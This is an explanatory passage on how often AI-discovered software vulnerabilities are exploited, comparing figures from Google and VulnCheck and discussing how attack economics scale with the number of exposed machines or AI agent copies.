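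The number of exploited flaws can rise even if the share stays the same. If exactly 1.4% were exploited in both years, the number would rise from about 670 to about 1,370. Recently recorded flaws have also had less time to be exploited, so the share exploited may still grow.

Direct counts of exploited flaws differ between organisations. Google's security researchers found that the number rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). VulnCheck counted nearly 500 in the first half of 2026, or about 80 a month, so the two clearly use different criteria. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, VulnCheck also found that the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication stayed roughly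 steady. Both sets of figures suggest that exploitation grew more slowly than discovery, but they differ on how much it grew.

VulnCheck's researcher concluded that AI is, for now, more likely to help defenders. Of 1,061 flaws that people found with AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The balance may be shifting toward attackers, because the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

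Even an exact count of exploited flaws wouldn't measure harm, because flaws differ in what they let an attacker do. Google found that 50% of the flaws it attributed to AI allowed attackers to run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. It thinks this largely reflects where researchers point their AI agents. Harm also depends on how many machines have the flaw, which affects whether anyone attacks at all. If an attack costs $10,000 to develop and earns $100 per machine, it loses money against 50 machines but makes $90,000 in profit against 1,000. Nagaraj and Lee make the same point about fleets of AI agents. If the cost of an attack is fixed and the reward grows with the number of copies, each new copy makes the others a more attractive target.
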